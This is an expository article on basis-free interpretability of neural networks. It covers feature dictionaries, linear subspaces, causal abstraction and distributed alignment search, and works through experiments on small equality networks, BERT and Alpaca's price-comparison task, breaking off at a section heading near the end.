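# Basis-free interpretability through subspaces and causal abstraction

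## Background: activations, dictionaries, subspaces and causal models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Someone with a network's weights can read and change every number it computes and still not know which numbers represent the subject of a sentence or the price of a house. Researchers have taken two broad approaches to connecting these numbers to human concepts. Some break everything the network computes at a layer into one long list of features and then label each feature. Others start with a single named concept, look for the part of the network's state that carries it, and test the finding by changing that part and observing the output. Methods that start with a named concept can be basis-free, meaning that they need only the part of the state that carries the concept, not a preferred set of axes or a list of features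 for the whole state.

### Activations and their coordinates

For a given input, each layer of a neural network computes an activation, which is a list of d numbers treated as a vector h in d-dimensional space. A language model computes one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers share a running sum called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has d = 768.

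Researchers loosely call each of the d entries a neuron. Many neurons help represent several unrelated concepts, a property now called polysemanticity. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation back to the 1980s.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden activation has two entries:

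h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and its output is correct for all four input pairs. Each neuron mixes x₁ and x₂, so neither neuron represents one input alone. Since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, the hidden layer is the input plane rotated by 20°. Rotating the axes back by the same angle makes the first coordinate equal x₁ and the second equal x₂.

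A change of basis describes the same points with different axes. In d dimensions, multiplying an activation vector h by an invertible d × d matrix R gives its new coordinates Rh, and multiplying those by R⁻¹ recovers the old ones. The meaning of a single coordinate depends entirely on the axes, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that concepts line up with the neurons.

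### Feature dictionaries

Turning the axes cannot be the whole answer if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a situation that researchers call superposition. A feature dictionary is a response to it: a fixed list of m directions, with m usually much larger than d, such that every activation at the layer is roughly a sum of a few of them. The usual tool for finding one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

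f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the m entries of f to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training needs no labels and minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty on using many features at once. The TopK variant instead keeps only the k largest entries. A person or another model then names a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The best-known example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activation steered the model's text towards the bridge, as Lee, Canby and colleagues recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

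If a dictionary listed the components a network itself uses, training it again should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed for an SAE's starting weights and counted a feature as shared when the other run had a close match for it. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, though roughly a tenth of the features almost never reappeared. Longer training reduced that share to about 8%, where it levelled off. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, is more optimistic and describes work that reached high consistency between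 runs, especially with TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than older designs. Some of this disagreement is probably due to differences in measurement. Song's preferred metric averages over matched pairs, so it can be high even when a minority of features have no match. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

Even if dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed perfectly, we would still have to choose a dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Leask and colleagues added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other features of the larger dictionaries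 were compounds. One for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of them active for any one object. A dictionary with nine features such as "blue square" needs only one active at a time, so it scores better while describing nothing new. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly argues that, in a hierarchy, dictionary learning inevitably splits a broad concept into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so the split is weak evidence that the network lacks the broad concept. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

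Gerasimov and colleagues also found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace each time. To test whether this could happen by itself, they built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features in almost every run, but each of the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs, because an SAE can choose its axes within the plane in many equally good ways. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, but where one does, the plane containing it is a better unit of analysis than any single feature.

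### Subspaces and the linear representation hypothesis

A linear subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling: a line through the origin, a plane through the origin, or the equivalent in k dimensions. To project an activation onto one, choose k perpendicular unit vectors inside the subspace, write them as the columns of a matrix U, and compute

Ph, where P = UUᵀ.

The projection Ph is the point in the subspace nearest to h, and h − Ph is the remainder. For a single direction u, the projection is (u·h)u. In the 20° network, the direction for x₁ is u = (0.94, 0.34). On the input (1, 1), the activation is (0.60, 1.28) and u·h is 1, the value of x₁.

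The choice of axes inside the subspace makes no difference. Rotating them by any k × k rotation Q gives the same projection, because (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. This is the precise sense in which a claim about a subspace is basis-free. Such a claim still depends on how length is measured, as Yao, Li and Liu point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). Stretching or shearing the whole space maps subspaces to subspaces but changes angles, and so can change which point in a subspace is nearest to a given vector. This matters in some parts of a transformer. Inside attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, we can rescale two sets of weights so that the changes cancel and the model's output stays the same. The angle between two vectors there therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of parameters. The same rescaling does not affect the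 residual stream.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts have subspaces. Much of its appeal comes from an old regularity in word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version is false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version can't be refuted by any counterexample. The survey's remedy is to state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs, and then test it. The result can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained on the activations reached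 62 to 75% accuracy for "white" and "black" pieces, but 99% for "mine" and "yours".

If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, that is evidence against encoding the day in a single direction, but not against encoding it in a subspace, because a circle lies in a plane. Yao and colleagues treat the two-dimensional case as fully compatible with linearity. Subspace methods therefore require only that one concept, at one place in one model, occupies a subspace of modest dimension. Each application has to establish this separately.

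### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables and a rule for each one that determines its value from the other variables or from outside circumstances. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is lit, and L records whether the room is light. The rule for L is "B₁ or B₂ or daylight".

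An intervention overrides one rule and leaves the rest in place. If someone unscrews the first bulb, B₁ is 0 whatever the switch does. If each bulb and the daylight are independently on half the time, the room is light 7/8 of the time before the intervention and 3/4 of the time after it. A counterfactual concerns a single occasion. Suppose it was night, the first bulb was lit and the second was not. If someone had unscrewed the first bulb, with everything else the same, the room would have been dark.

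A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights determining how they are computed. An ordinary forward pass is deterministic for a given input, so rerunning the network with one activation changed gives the exact counterfactual, which nobody can obtain for an economy or, so far, for a brain.

It remains to decide what to write in place of the old activation. Invented numbers could put the network into a state that no input would ever produce. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, borrows the value from a second input instead. Take these two openings:

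- Base: "The author near the trees"
- Source: "The pilots near the trees"

We first run the model on the source and save its activation at the word "pilots" at some layer. We then run it on the base and, at the same layer, replace the whole activation at "author" with the saved one. The later layers run as usual. If the model would have continued the base with "is" but now continues with "are", then information that matters for the verb passed through "author" at that layer.

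The experiment found a location that carries grammatical number, but it did not isolate number. The saved vector also encodes other information, such as that the sentence is about pilots, and the swap transferred all of it. The natural refinement is to swap only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace.

### Present, used, or part of an algorithm

Three claims about a concept are easy to run together, and each needs evidence of its own.

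The weakest claim is that the activation contains the information. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that computes w·h + b to predict a label from the activation h. High accuracy on new examples shows that the label can be read from the activation. It may not even show that the probe detects the intended concept, since a probe can rely on something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency, or memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label and tests whether the probe does just as well.

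A network may also make no use of a label that a probe can read from its activations, so showing that it uses the label requires intervening on those activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches that showed the objects, yet swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing SAE features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

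Causal abstraction explains how a network computes its answer by proposing an algorithm and checking that the network follows it. An effect on the output is not enough to establish this. For the 20° network, the proposed algorithm, or high-level model, has three variables: V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and V₃ is "V₁ and V₂". An alignment map assigns a part of the network to each variable, and the obvious map pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we replace the first variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1, so the answer should be "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

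So a network that never errs on ordinary inputs fails the test under this map. The fault lies with the map and not with the algorithm: pair V₁ and V₂ with the coordinates along the rotated axes, and every swap comes out right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues write the general condition as

τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, and τ translates network values into high-level values. Intervening in the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the high-level model. Trained networks seldom satisfy this for every swap, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the two answers agree.

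### Where causal abstraction came from

The theory of causal abstraction began outside neural network research, with the question of when a coarse description and a fine one describe the same system. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) use the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease, with contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so "set total cholesterol to this level" has no definite effect. Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such variables by requiring an exact transformation, in which each permitted intervention on the fine model has a counterpart on the coarse one and both lead to the same distribution of outcomes. A variable proposed for a neural network has the same problem if it combines things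 that later layers treat differently.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought the definition was too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of the mapping between interventions, could make clearly different models count as versions of each other. Their stricter notion, constructive abstraction, sorts the fine-grained variables into separate groups and assigns each group to one coarse variable. For example, 99 individual votes can be replaced with the totals of three blocs of voters. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) relaxed the requirement of an exact match, because high-level models in science are generally only approximately right.

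*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applied interchange interventions to BERT, an early transformer, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At the most promising of 36 locations, BERT behaved like a small hand-written algorithm on several subsets of the examples, the largest with 98 members. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) connected such experiments to the formal theory. Both the theory and its applications still assumed that each high-level variable had its own separate set of neurons, and researchers searched for the right set by trial and error. In 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which dropped that assumption and learned a subspace by gradient descent.

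In the journal version of causal abstraction theory, published in May 2025, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues widen the definition of intervention to allow transforming the activations by any invertible map, intervening on the new coordinates, and transforming back. Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering all become special cases of this framework. They do not assume the linear representation hypothesis, which they consider too restrictive, and leave it to experiment whether a rotation is enough in a given network. Their definitions do take the high-level model as given, so someone has to write down the algorithm and name its variables before there is anything to test.

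## How distributed alignment search works: a network that compares pairs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace of an activation represents a variable in a proposed algorithm. In the two-neuron network for "and", the first neuron alone is not the right subspace. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), swapping that neuron left the sum 0.26 below the threshold of 1.8, so the network answered "false" where the algorithm requires "true".

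The swap works if we first rotate both activations back by 20°. The base activation (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0, 1), and the source activation (0.60, 1.28) becomes (1, 1). We then replace the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, which gives (1, 1), and rotate forward again to get (0.60, 1.28). The network now computes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08 and outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

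The second swap produced an activation that the input (1, 1) also produces, but the first produced (0.60, 0.94), which no input to this network can produce. This problem is common in larger networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that standard interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not otherwise use.

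Despite this failure, swapping the first neuron usually gives the right output. Four bases and four sources give 16 possible swaps of the first variable, and the neuron swap gets 15 of them right, an accuracy of 94%. But 12 of the 16 swaps should leave the output unchanged, so doing nothing would score 75%. The neuron swap gets three of the other four right. This kind of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs of inputs were tested.

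### Constructive abstraction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues use Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction as the standard for whether an algorithm describes a network. It requires that, for every input, the result of every intervention on the groups of neurons assigned to the variables translates to the result of the matching intervention on the algorithm. A single failed swap refutes the claim, so the neuron alignment for "and" fails despite its score of 94%.

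For inputs and outputs, the translation follows from how people use the network, where 1 stands for "true" and so does a positive output. For the variables in between, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for "true", so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues derive the translation from the inputs. They run the network on an input and assign to the group's activation the value that the algorithm's variable has for the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation in the group but different values of the variable, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. The construction gives a meaning only to activations that some input produces.

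In the distributed version, the groups consist of transformed coordinates instead of neurons. After a rotation by −20°, the algorithm for "and" is a constructive abstraction of the network.

### Why the axes do not matter

Let b and s be the activations for the base and the source at one layer, each with d entries. Let R be an orthogonal d × d matrix, meaning that RᵀR is the identity matrix I. Such a matrix changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles. Choose k of the new coordinates to stand for the variable, and let E be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each chosen coordinate and a 0 for every other. The distributed interchange intervention takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and then rotates back:

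b_new = Rᵀ[(I − E)Rb + ERs]

Multiplying out and using RᵀR = I gives

b_new = b + P(s − b), where P = RᵀER.

If U is the matrix whose columns are the k chosen rows of R, then P = UUᵀ, the projection onto the subspace those rows span. The intervention adds the part of s − b that lies in this subspace to the base activation b. *ReFT* (2024), which adapts this intervention to fine-tune language models, gives the same formula as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where R contains only the k chosen rows.

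R now matters only through the subspace it defines. P is the same whichever axes are chosen inside that subspace, so the new activation, the network's output and every score based on that output are the same too. DAS is basis-free in this sense, which also limits what it can establish. If a variable occupies a plane, the result does not favour one pair of axes in the plane over another, so a researcher who gives each axis its own meaning needs further evidence.

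When an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. With two sources, the new activation is b + P₁(s₁ − b) + P₂(s₂ − b).

The right angles are an assumption of the method. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, explains them by saying that the causal variables are independent, but a network could store two independent variables along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose that h = x₁a + x₂c for directions a and c. Replacing x₁ without disturbing x₂ requires a projection P with Pa = a and Pc = 0, and an orthogonal projection can satisfy both only if a and c are perpendicular. Without the right angles, the swap would be R⁻¹ER(s − b), which depends on the directions chosen to stay fixed as well as on the subspace.

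Geiger, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the transformation does not have to be orthogonal, or even linear. They expected the linear connections inside networks to make more general transformations unnecessary, and left nonlinear alignment maps to later work.

### Learning the subspace

There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so the earlier trial-and-error searches could cover only a tiny fraction. Subspaces vary continuously, which makes it possible to improve a poor one in small steps. DAS starts from an initial R and repeats the following procedure over many pairs of inputs:

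1. Run the algorithm on the base input, with the variable set to the value it has for the source input, and record the answer y*.
2. Run the network on the source input and save the activation s.
3. Run the network on the base input, replace its activation b with b + P(s − b), and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Adjust R so that the network gives y* a higher probability.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the two answers:

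loss(R) = −Σ log p(y* | base input, with b replaced by b + P(s − b))

The network's weights stay fixed during training, and the software keeps R orthogonal. Unlike a probe, DAS computes its loss from the network's output. The gradient therefore passes back through the later layers, and a subspace that those layers ignore cannot reduce the loss.

After training, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which here is the share of swaps after which the network outputs y*. If the IIA were 100% over all possible swaps, the algorithm would be a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call lower scores approximate abstraction, and they consider the ranking of rival algorithms by IIA more informative than any single score.

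Gradient descent automates only the search for a subspace. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the "what-then-where" methods, which start from a hypothesis and then look for it in the network. Researchers have to supply the algorithm, its variables, and pairs of inputs for which the value of each variable is known. Such pairs are easy to produce for artificial tasks but much harder for a concept such as honesty. Researchers also have to choose the layer and, in a language model, the token. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *HyperDAS* (2025) that DAS assumes a brute-force search over these locations is feasible. The original method also requires researchers to find the number of dimensions, k, by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it.

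Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers, so how much DAS has to learn depends strongly on k. An 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-neuron layer takes 64 numbers, while a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional activation takes 131,072. The larger search can fit chance patterns in the training pairs much more easily.

### Are both pairs the same?

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z). The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, AABB and ABCD are true, while BBCD and ABCC are false.

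The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether w equals x and whether y equals z, and outputs "true" if they agree. In the base input BBCD, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input ABCC, the left pair does not match. If we replace the base's left variable with its value from the source, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true". If a network follows this algorithm, its output should also become "true" when we replace the part of its activation that encodes the left variable with the same part from the source.

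Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, builds a network by hand for which the right part is obvious. Each object is a vector of two numbers. The first four neurons of the first layer compute the positive and negative differences between w and x, and the other four do the same for y and z. If A is the total difference within the left pair and C the total difference within the right pair, the network ends by computing

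|A − C| − 0.999999(A + C)

and outputs "false" when the result is positive. If both pairs match, the result is zero. If only one does, the result is slightly positive, and if neither does, it is normally well below zero. Swapping the first four neurons replaces A with its value from the source and leaves C alone, so this network passes the swap test on every pair in a sample of 2,048.

In a trained network, nobody assigns neurons to pairs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons until they made no errors, including on objects they had not seen in training. The objects were random vectors, so the networks could not succeed by memorising them. They then compared three algorithms, all of which always give the right answer:

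- Both equalities: compute whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compare the two results.
- Left equality: compute only whether w equals x, and leave everything else to the last step.
- First object: copy w, and leave everything else to the last step.

For each algorithm, they ran DAS at each layer with several subspace sizes, on 640,000 training pairs. The table gives the best IIA at each layer over all network and subspace sizes. Guessing scores about 0.50.

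| Algorithm | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Search over neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Left equality | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| First object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At the first layer, the network behaves as if it had computed the two equalities, not as if it had merely copied the first object. The perfect score needed 8 dimensions for each variable in a layer of 16, so the two subspaces together filled the whole layer. Much smaller subspaces did nearly as well, so the localisation is stronger than that result suggests. The IIA was 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one.

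DAS's advantage over the search over neurons is smaller than the table suggests. That search tried only 32 groups of neighbouring neurons, and the order of neurons in a trained layer is arbitrary. It missed a better group: when Geiger, Wu and colleagues instead took the neurons closest to the axes that DAS had learned, the IIA rose from 0.60 to 0.73. That is still far below 1.00, which supports the view that this network spreads each equality over many neurons. The search over neurons was also faster, taking 31 seconds against 502 for DAS.

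The high scores for the first two algorithms are compatible. Removing a variable from a correct algorithm and leaving its computation to the next step gives a less detailed algorithm that is also correct. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this operation marginalisation. If the network computes both equalities, then it also computes the left one. It is therefore puzzling that, in the 16-neuron network with 8 dimensions per variable, DAS reached 1.00 for both equalities but only 0.90 for the left equality alone. Assuming that both searches used the same trained network, the left subspace from the first search should have scored nearly 1.00 in the second, but gradient descent apparently failed to find it.

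DAS also seems to have missed a better subspace at the third layer, where it scored only 0.50 for the left equality, while the search over neurons scored 0.57. Every group of neurons spans a subspace that DAS could have chosen. Geiger, Wu and colleagues say that the starting value of R matters, so they report the best of three runs. A low IIA may therefore mean that the subspace does not exist or that the search failed to find it.

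The scores were measured on the same pairs that DAS used to learn the subspaces. This is probably a minor problem here, because 64 learned numbers can hardly overfit 640,000 pairs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and measured IIA on held-out pairs. With linear alignment maps, they found the same pattern, including a large fall by the third layer.

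### The fall in later layers

It is tempting to conclude from the fall that the network has finished with the two equalities by the third layer and kept only the answer. For this layer, however, a perfect score was impossible from the start. The network computes its decision from the third layer with a weighted sum, w·h + c, which is positive for "true". After a swap, the sum becomes

w·(b + P(s − b)) + c = (w − Pw)·b + (Pw)·s + c

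This is one number that depends only on the base plus another that depends only on the source. Call them f and g. The algorithm needs the sum to be positive when the right pair in the base and the left pair in the source both match or both differ, and negative otherwise:

f(match) + g(match) > 0  
f(differ) + g(differ) > 0  
f(match) + g(differ) < 0  
f(differ) + g(match) < 0

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, so the four cannot all hold. At least one swap in four must fail, and on a balanced set of swaps the IIA at this layer cannot exceed 0.75, whatever the network has learned. The "and" network does not have this problem because adding two numbers and comparing the sum with a threshold can compute "and" but cannot decide whether two things are the same.

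The observed scores of about 0.50 are lower still, so this limit does not explain the whole fall. It also does not apply to the second layer, which has another nonlinear layer after it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the information becomes harder to manipulate with linear maps in deeper layers, and in their experiments the scores did not fall when they used nonlinear maps. A low IIA under a linear map therefore does not show that the network has discarded a variable.

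The same caution applies to the first object, which scored about 0.50 everywhere. Sutter and colleagues report signs that the hidden layers encode the object's identity. The low scores mean only that DAS found no linear subspace where swapping that object produces the output the algorithm predicts.

### Equality or just two objects?

A subspace could pass the swap test for "w equals x" perfectly even if it only contained copies of w and x, which later layers compared. Swapping the subspace would bring over both objects from the source, so it would also transfer whether they matched. The result would be the same as for a network that had already computed the equality and stored only "true" or "false" in the subspace.

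To distinguish these cases, Geiger, Wu and colleagues kept the learned subspace fixed and ran DAS again inside it, looking for a subspace half its size that carried only the identity of the first object. If the larger subspace stored two objects, swapping the smaller one should exchange w and leave x in place. The IIA was between 0.50 and 0.51 for every size they tried. They conclude that the network encodes an abstract relation and does not just store the objects.

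That conclusion is reasonable but somewhat stronger than the test supports. The second search could have missed a suitable subspace, as the first apparently did for the left equality. It also considered only linear subspaces of one size inside each parent. However, the success of a single direction for each equality, with an IIA of 0.88, supports the conclusion, because one number cannot easily store two vectors of four numbers each.

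### Networks with random weights

With enough freedom, a search might find a subspace that produces the desired outputs in any network at all. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the width of the hidden layer. In narrow networks, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, the IIA began to rise. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a later blog post, reports an IIA of 0.64 for a layer 256 times as wide as the input, which would be 4,096 neurons.

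A wide random layer computes thousands of arbitrary functions of its input. Some combinations of them happen to influence the output in the desired way, and a larger layer gives DAS more combinations to choose from. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe the control as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The control supports their main result, since the trained networks had hidden layers no wider than their inputs and reached an IIA of 1.00. But 0.64 is clearly above chance for a network that cannot do the task, so a moderate score in a wide layer should be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same width. The restriction to linear maps also matters, because Sutter and colleagues exceeded 80% on untrained equality networks with nonlinear maps.

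### Word pairs in BERT

The second experiment used BERT, an early transformer, and a task from the 2020 interchange experiments, which had found partial matches to a small algorithm in the same model. Each example consists of two sentences that differ in one word, and the model judges whether the first implies the second. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of implication, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation.

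Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it made no errors and then searched the activation at one special token, whose final activation the model uses to classify the sentences. They restricted the search to this token because a full rotation matrix over all the tokens would have had about 15 billion entries. At layer 9 of 12, the IIA was 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable and 0.96 with 64. When they instead used the individual neurons closest to the learned axes, the IIA fell to 0.51.

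At layer 7, the algorithm with both variables reached at most 0.67, but entailment alone reached 0.91. Perhaps the information about negation arrives at this token between layers 7 and 9.

These scores also come from training pairs, and overfitting is a more serious concern here than in the equality task because the search for the entailment variable had only 10,000 pairs, while specifying a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions takes 131,072 numbers. The 2023 experiments did not include an untrained BERT as a control, but *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* later added one and found an IIA of 0.952 for the trained model, against 0.36 to 0.39 for BERT with random weights. This makes it unlikely that the search alone accounts for the high score. The control's score is odd, however, because random guessing should give about 0.50. The untrained model may have always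 given the same answer, in which case its score would be the share of test pairs with that answer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then looked inside the entailment subspace, as they had for the left equality. This time they searched for a smaller subspace that carried the identity of a single word. They had to choose replacement words for the test pairs carefully, because randomly replacing "taxi" with "tree" would leave no clear relation to "car". The second search succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a data structure holding two word identities, from which later layers could still compute the relation.

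The published scores cover only one word at a time, and the description is not quite consistent about which one. It is the word in the first sentence according to the main text, but the word in the second according to the appendix. The evidence that the subspace divides into two words is therefore less complete than the evidence that it contains at least one. Even one word is enough to undermine the original label of entailment. Entailment had an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9 for every subspace size, and the subspace was found to hold more than the relation between the words only when a second hypothesis, about individual words, was tested.

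## A price-comparison task in a seven-billion-parameter model

In the first DAS experiments, researchers trained each network on its task until it made no errors. Later in 2023, in *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model that nobody had trained for the task they studied. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. It has seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 entries.

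The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and otherwise no, and then gives a price. Wu and colleagues needed a task with an intermediate step that a model of this size could do. They tried mathematics, logic, code and question answering on several models and mostly failed to find one. Alpaca was right only 85% of the time on the price task, even after they excluded price ranges narrower than 2.50 dollars or wider than 7.50 dollars, where it made more mistakes.

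They compared four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer:

- Left boundary: check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave everything else to the last step.
- Left and right boundary: check the price against each bound, and say yes if it passes both checks.
- Midpoint distance: compute the midpoint of the bracket, and say yes if the price is within half the bracket's width of it.
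- Bracket identity: store the two bounds as one interval, and leave the comparison to the last step.

Suppose the base input is a price of 1.50 with the bracket 2.50 to 7.50, and the source is a price of 9.50 with the bracket 3.50 to 8.50. The answer to both is "no". The source price is above its lower bound, so if we copy the left-boundary variable into the base, 1.50 counts as high enough and the answer becomes "yes". A subspace that held only the source's price would fail this test, because 9.50 is also outside the base's bracket.

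### Learning the size of the subspace

With up to 4,096 dimensions to choose from, trying every subspace size k is impractical, so Boundless DAS learns the size together with the rotation R. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, and takes that share of the coordinate from the source and the rest from the base:

b_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rb + m ∘ Rs]

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Each variable gets the coordinates between two boundaries, l and u, with blurred edges:

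mᵢ = sigmoid((i − l)/β) × sigmoid((u − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weights change smoothly as l and u move, and gradient descent can adjust the boundaries. β sets how gradual the boundaries are, and Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 during training. At β = 50, a coordinate ten places below l still has a weight of about 0.45 if u is far away. At β = 0.1, its weight is practically zero. For the final test, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the intervention back into an ordinary subspace swap.

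In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the activation's dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, and the IIA held steady as the subspace shrank. In the other runs, the boundary shrank to zero.

### Which algorithm fits

Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs of inputs and tested on another 1,000, so these scores come from new pairs, unlike those for the equality networks. The table gives the best IIA over all the layers and tokens they searched.

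| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Both boundary algorithms score above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Because Alpaca makes mistakes and the algorithms don't, one would not expect scores much higher than that. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached on its own.

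The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than it appears from the table. The search covered only the tokens from the first digit of the price onwards, but the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could store the bracket at those earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when it processes the price. The low scores are therefore evidence against a bracket or midpoint stored at the later tokens, but they don't show what the model represents earlier.

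The IIA for the boundary checks was highest around layer 10, at a token shortly after the price. It fell over the next four tokens and was high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model completes the checks at the earlier token and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

### Changing the prompt

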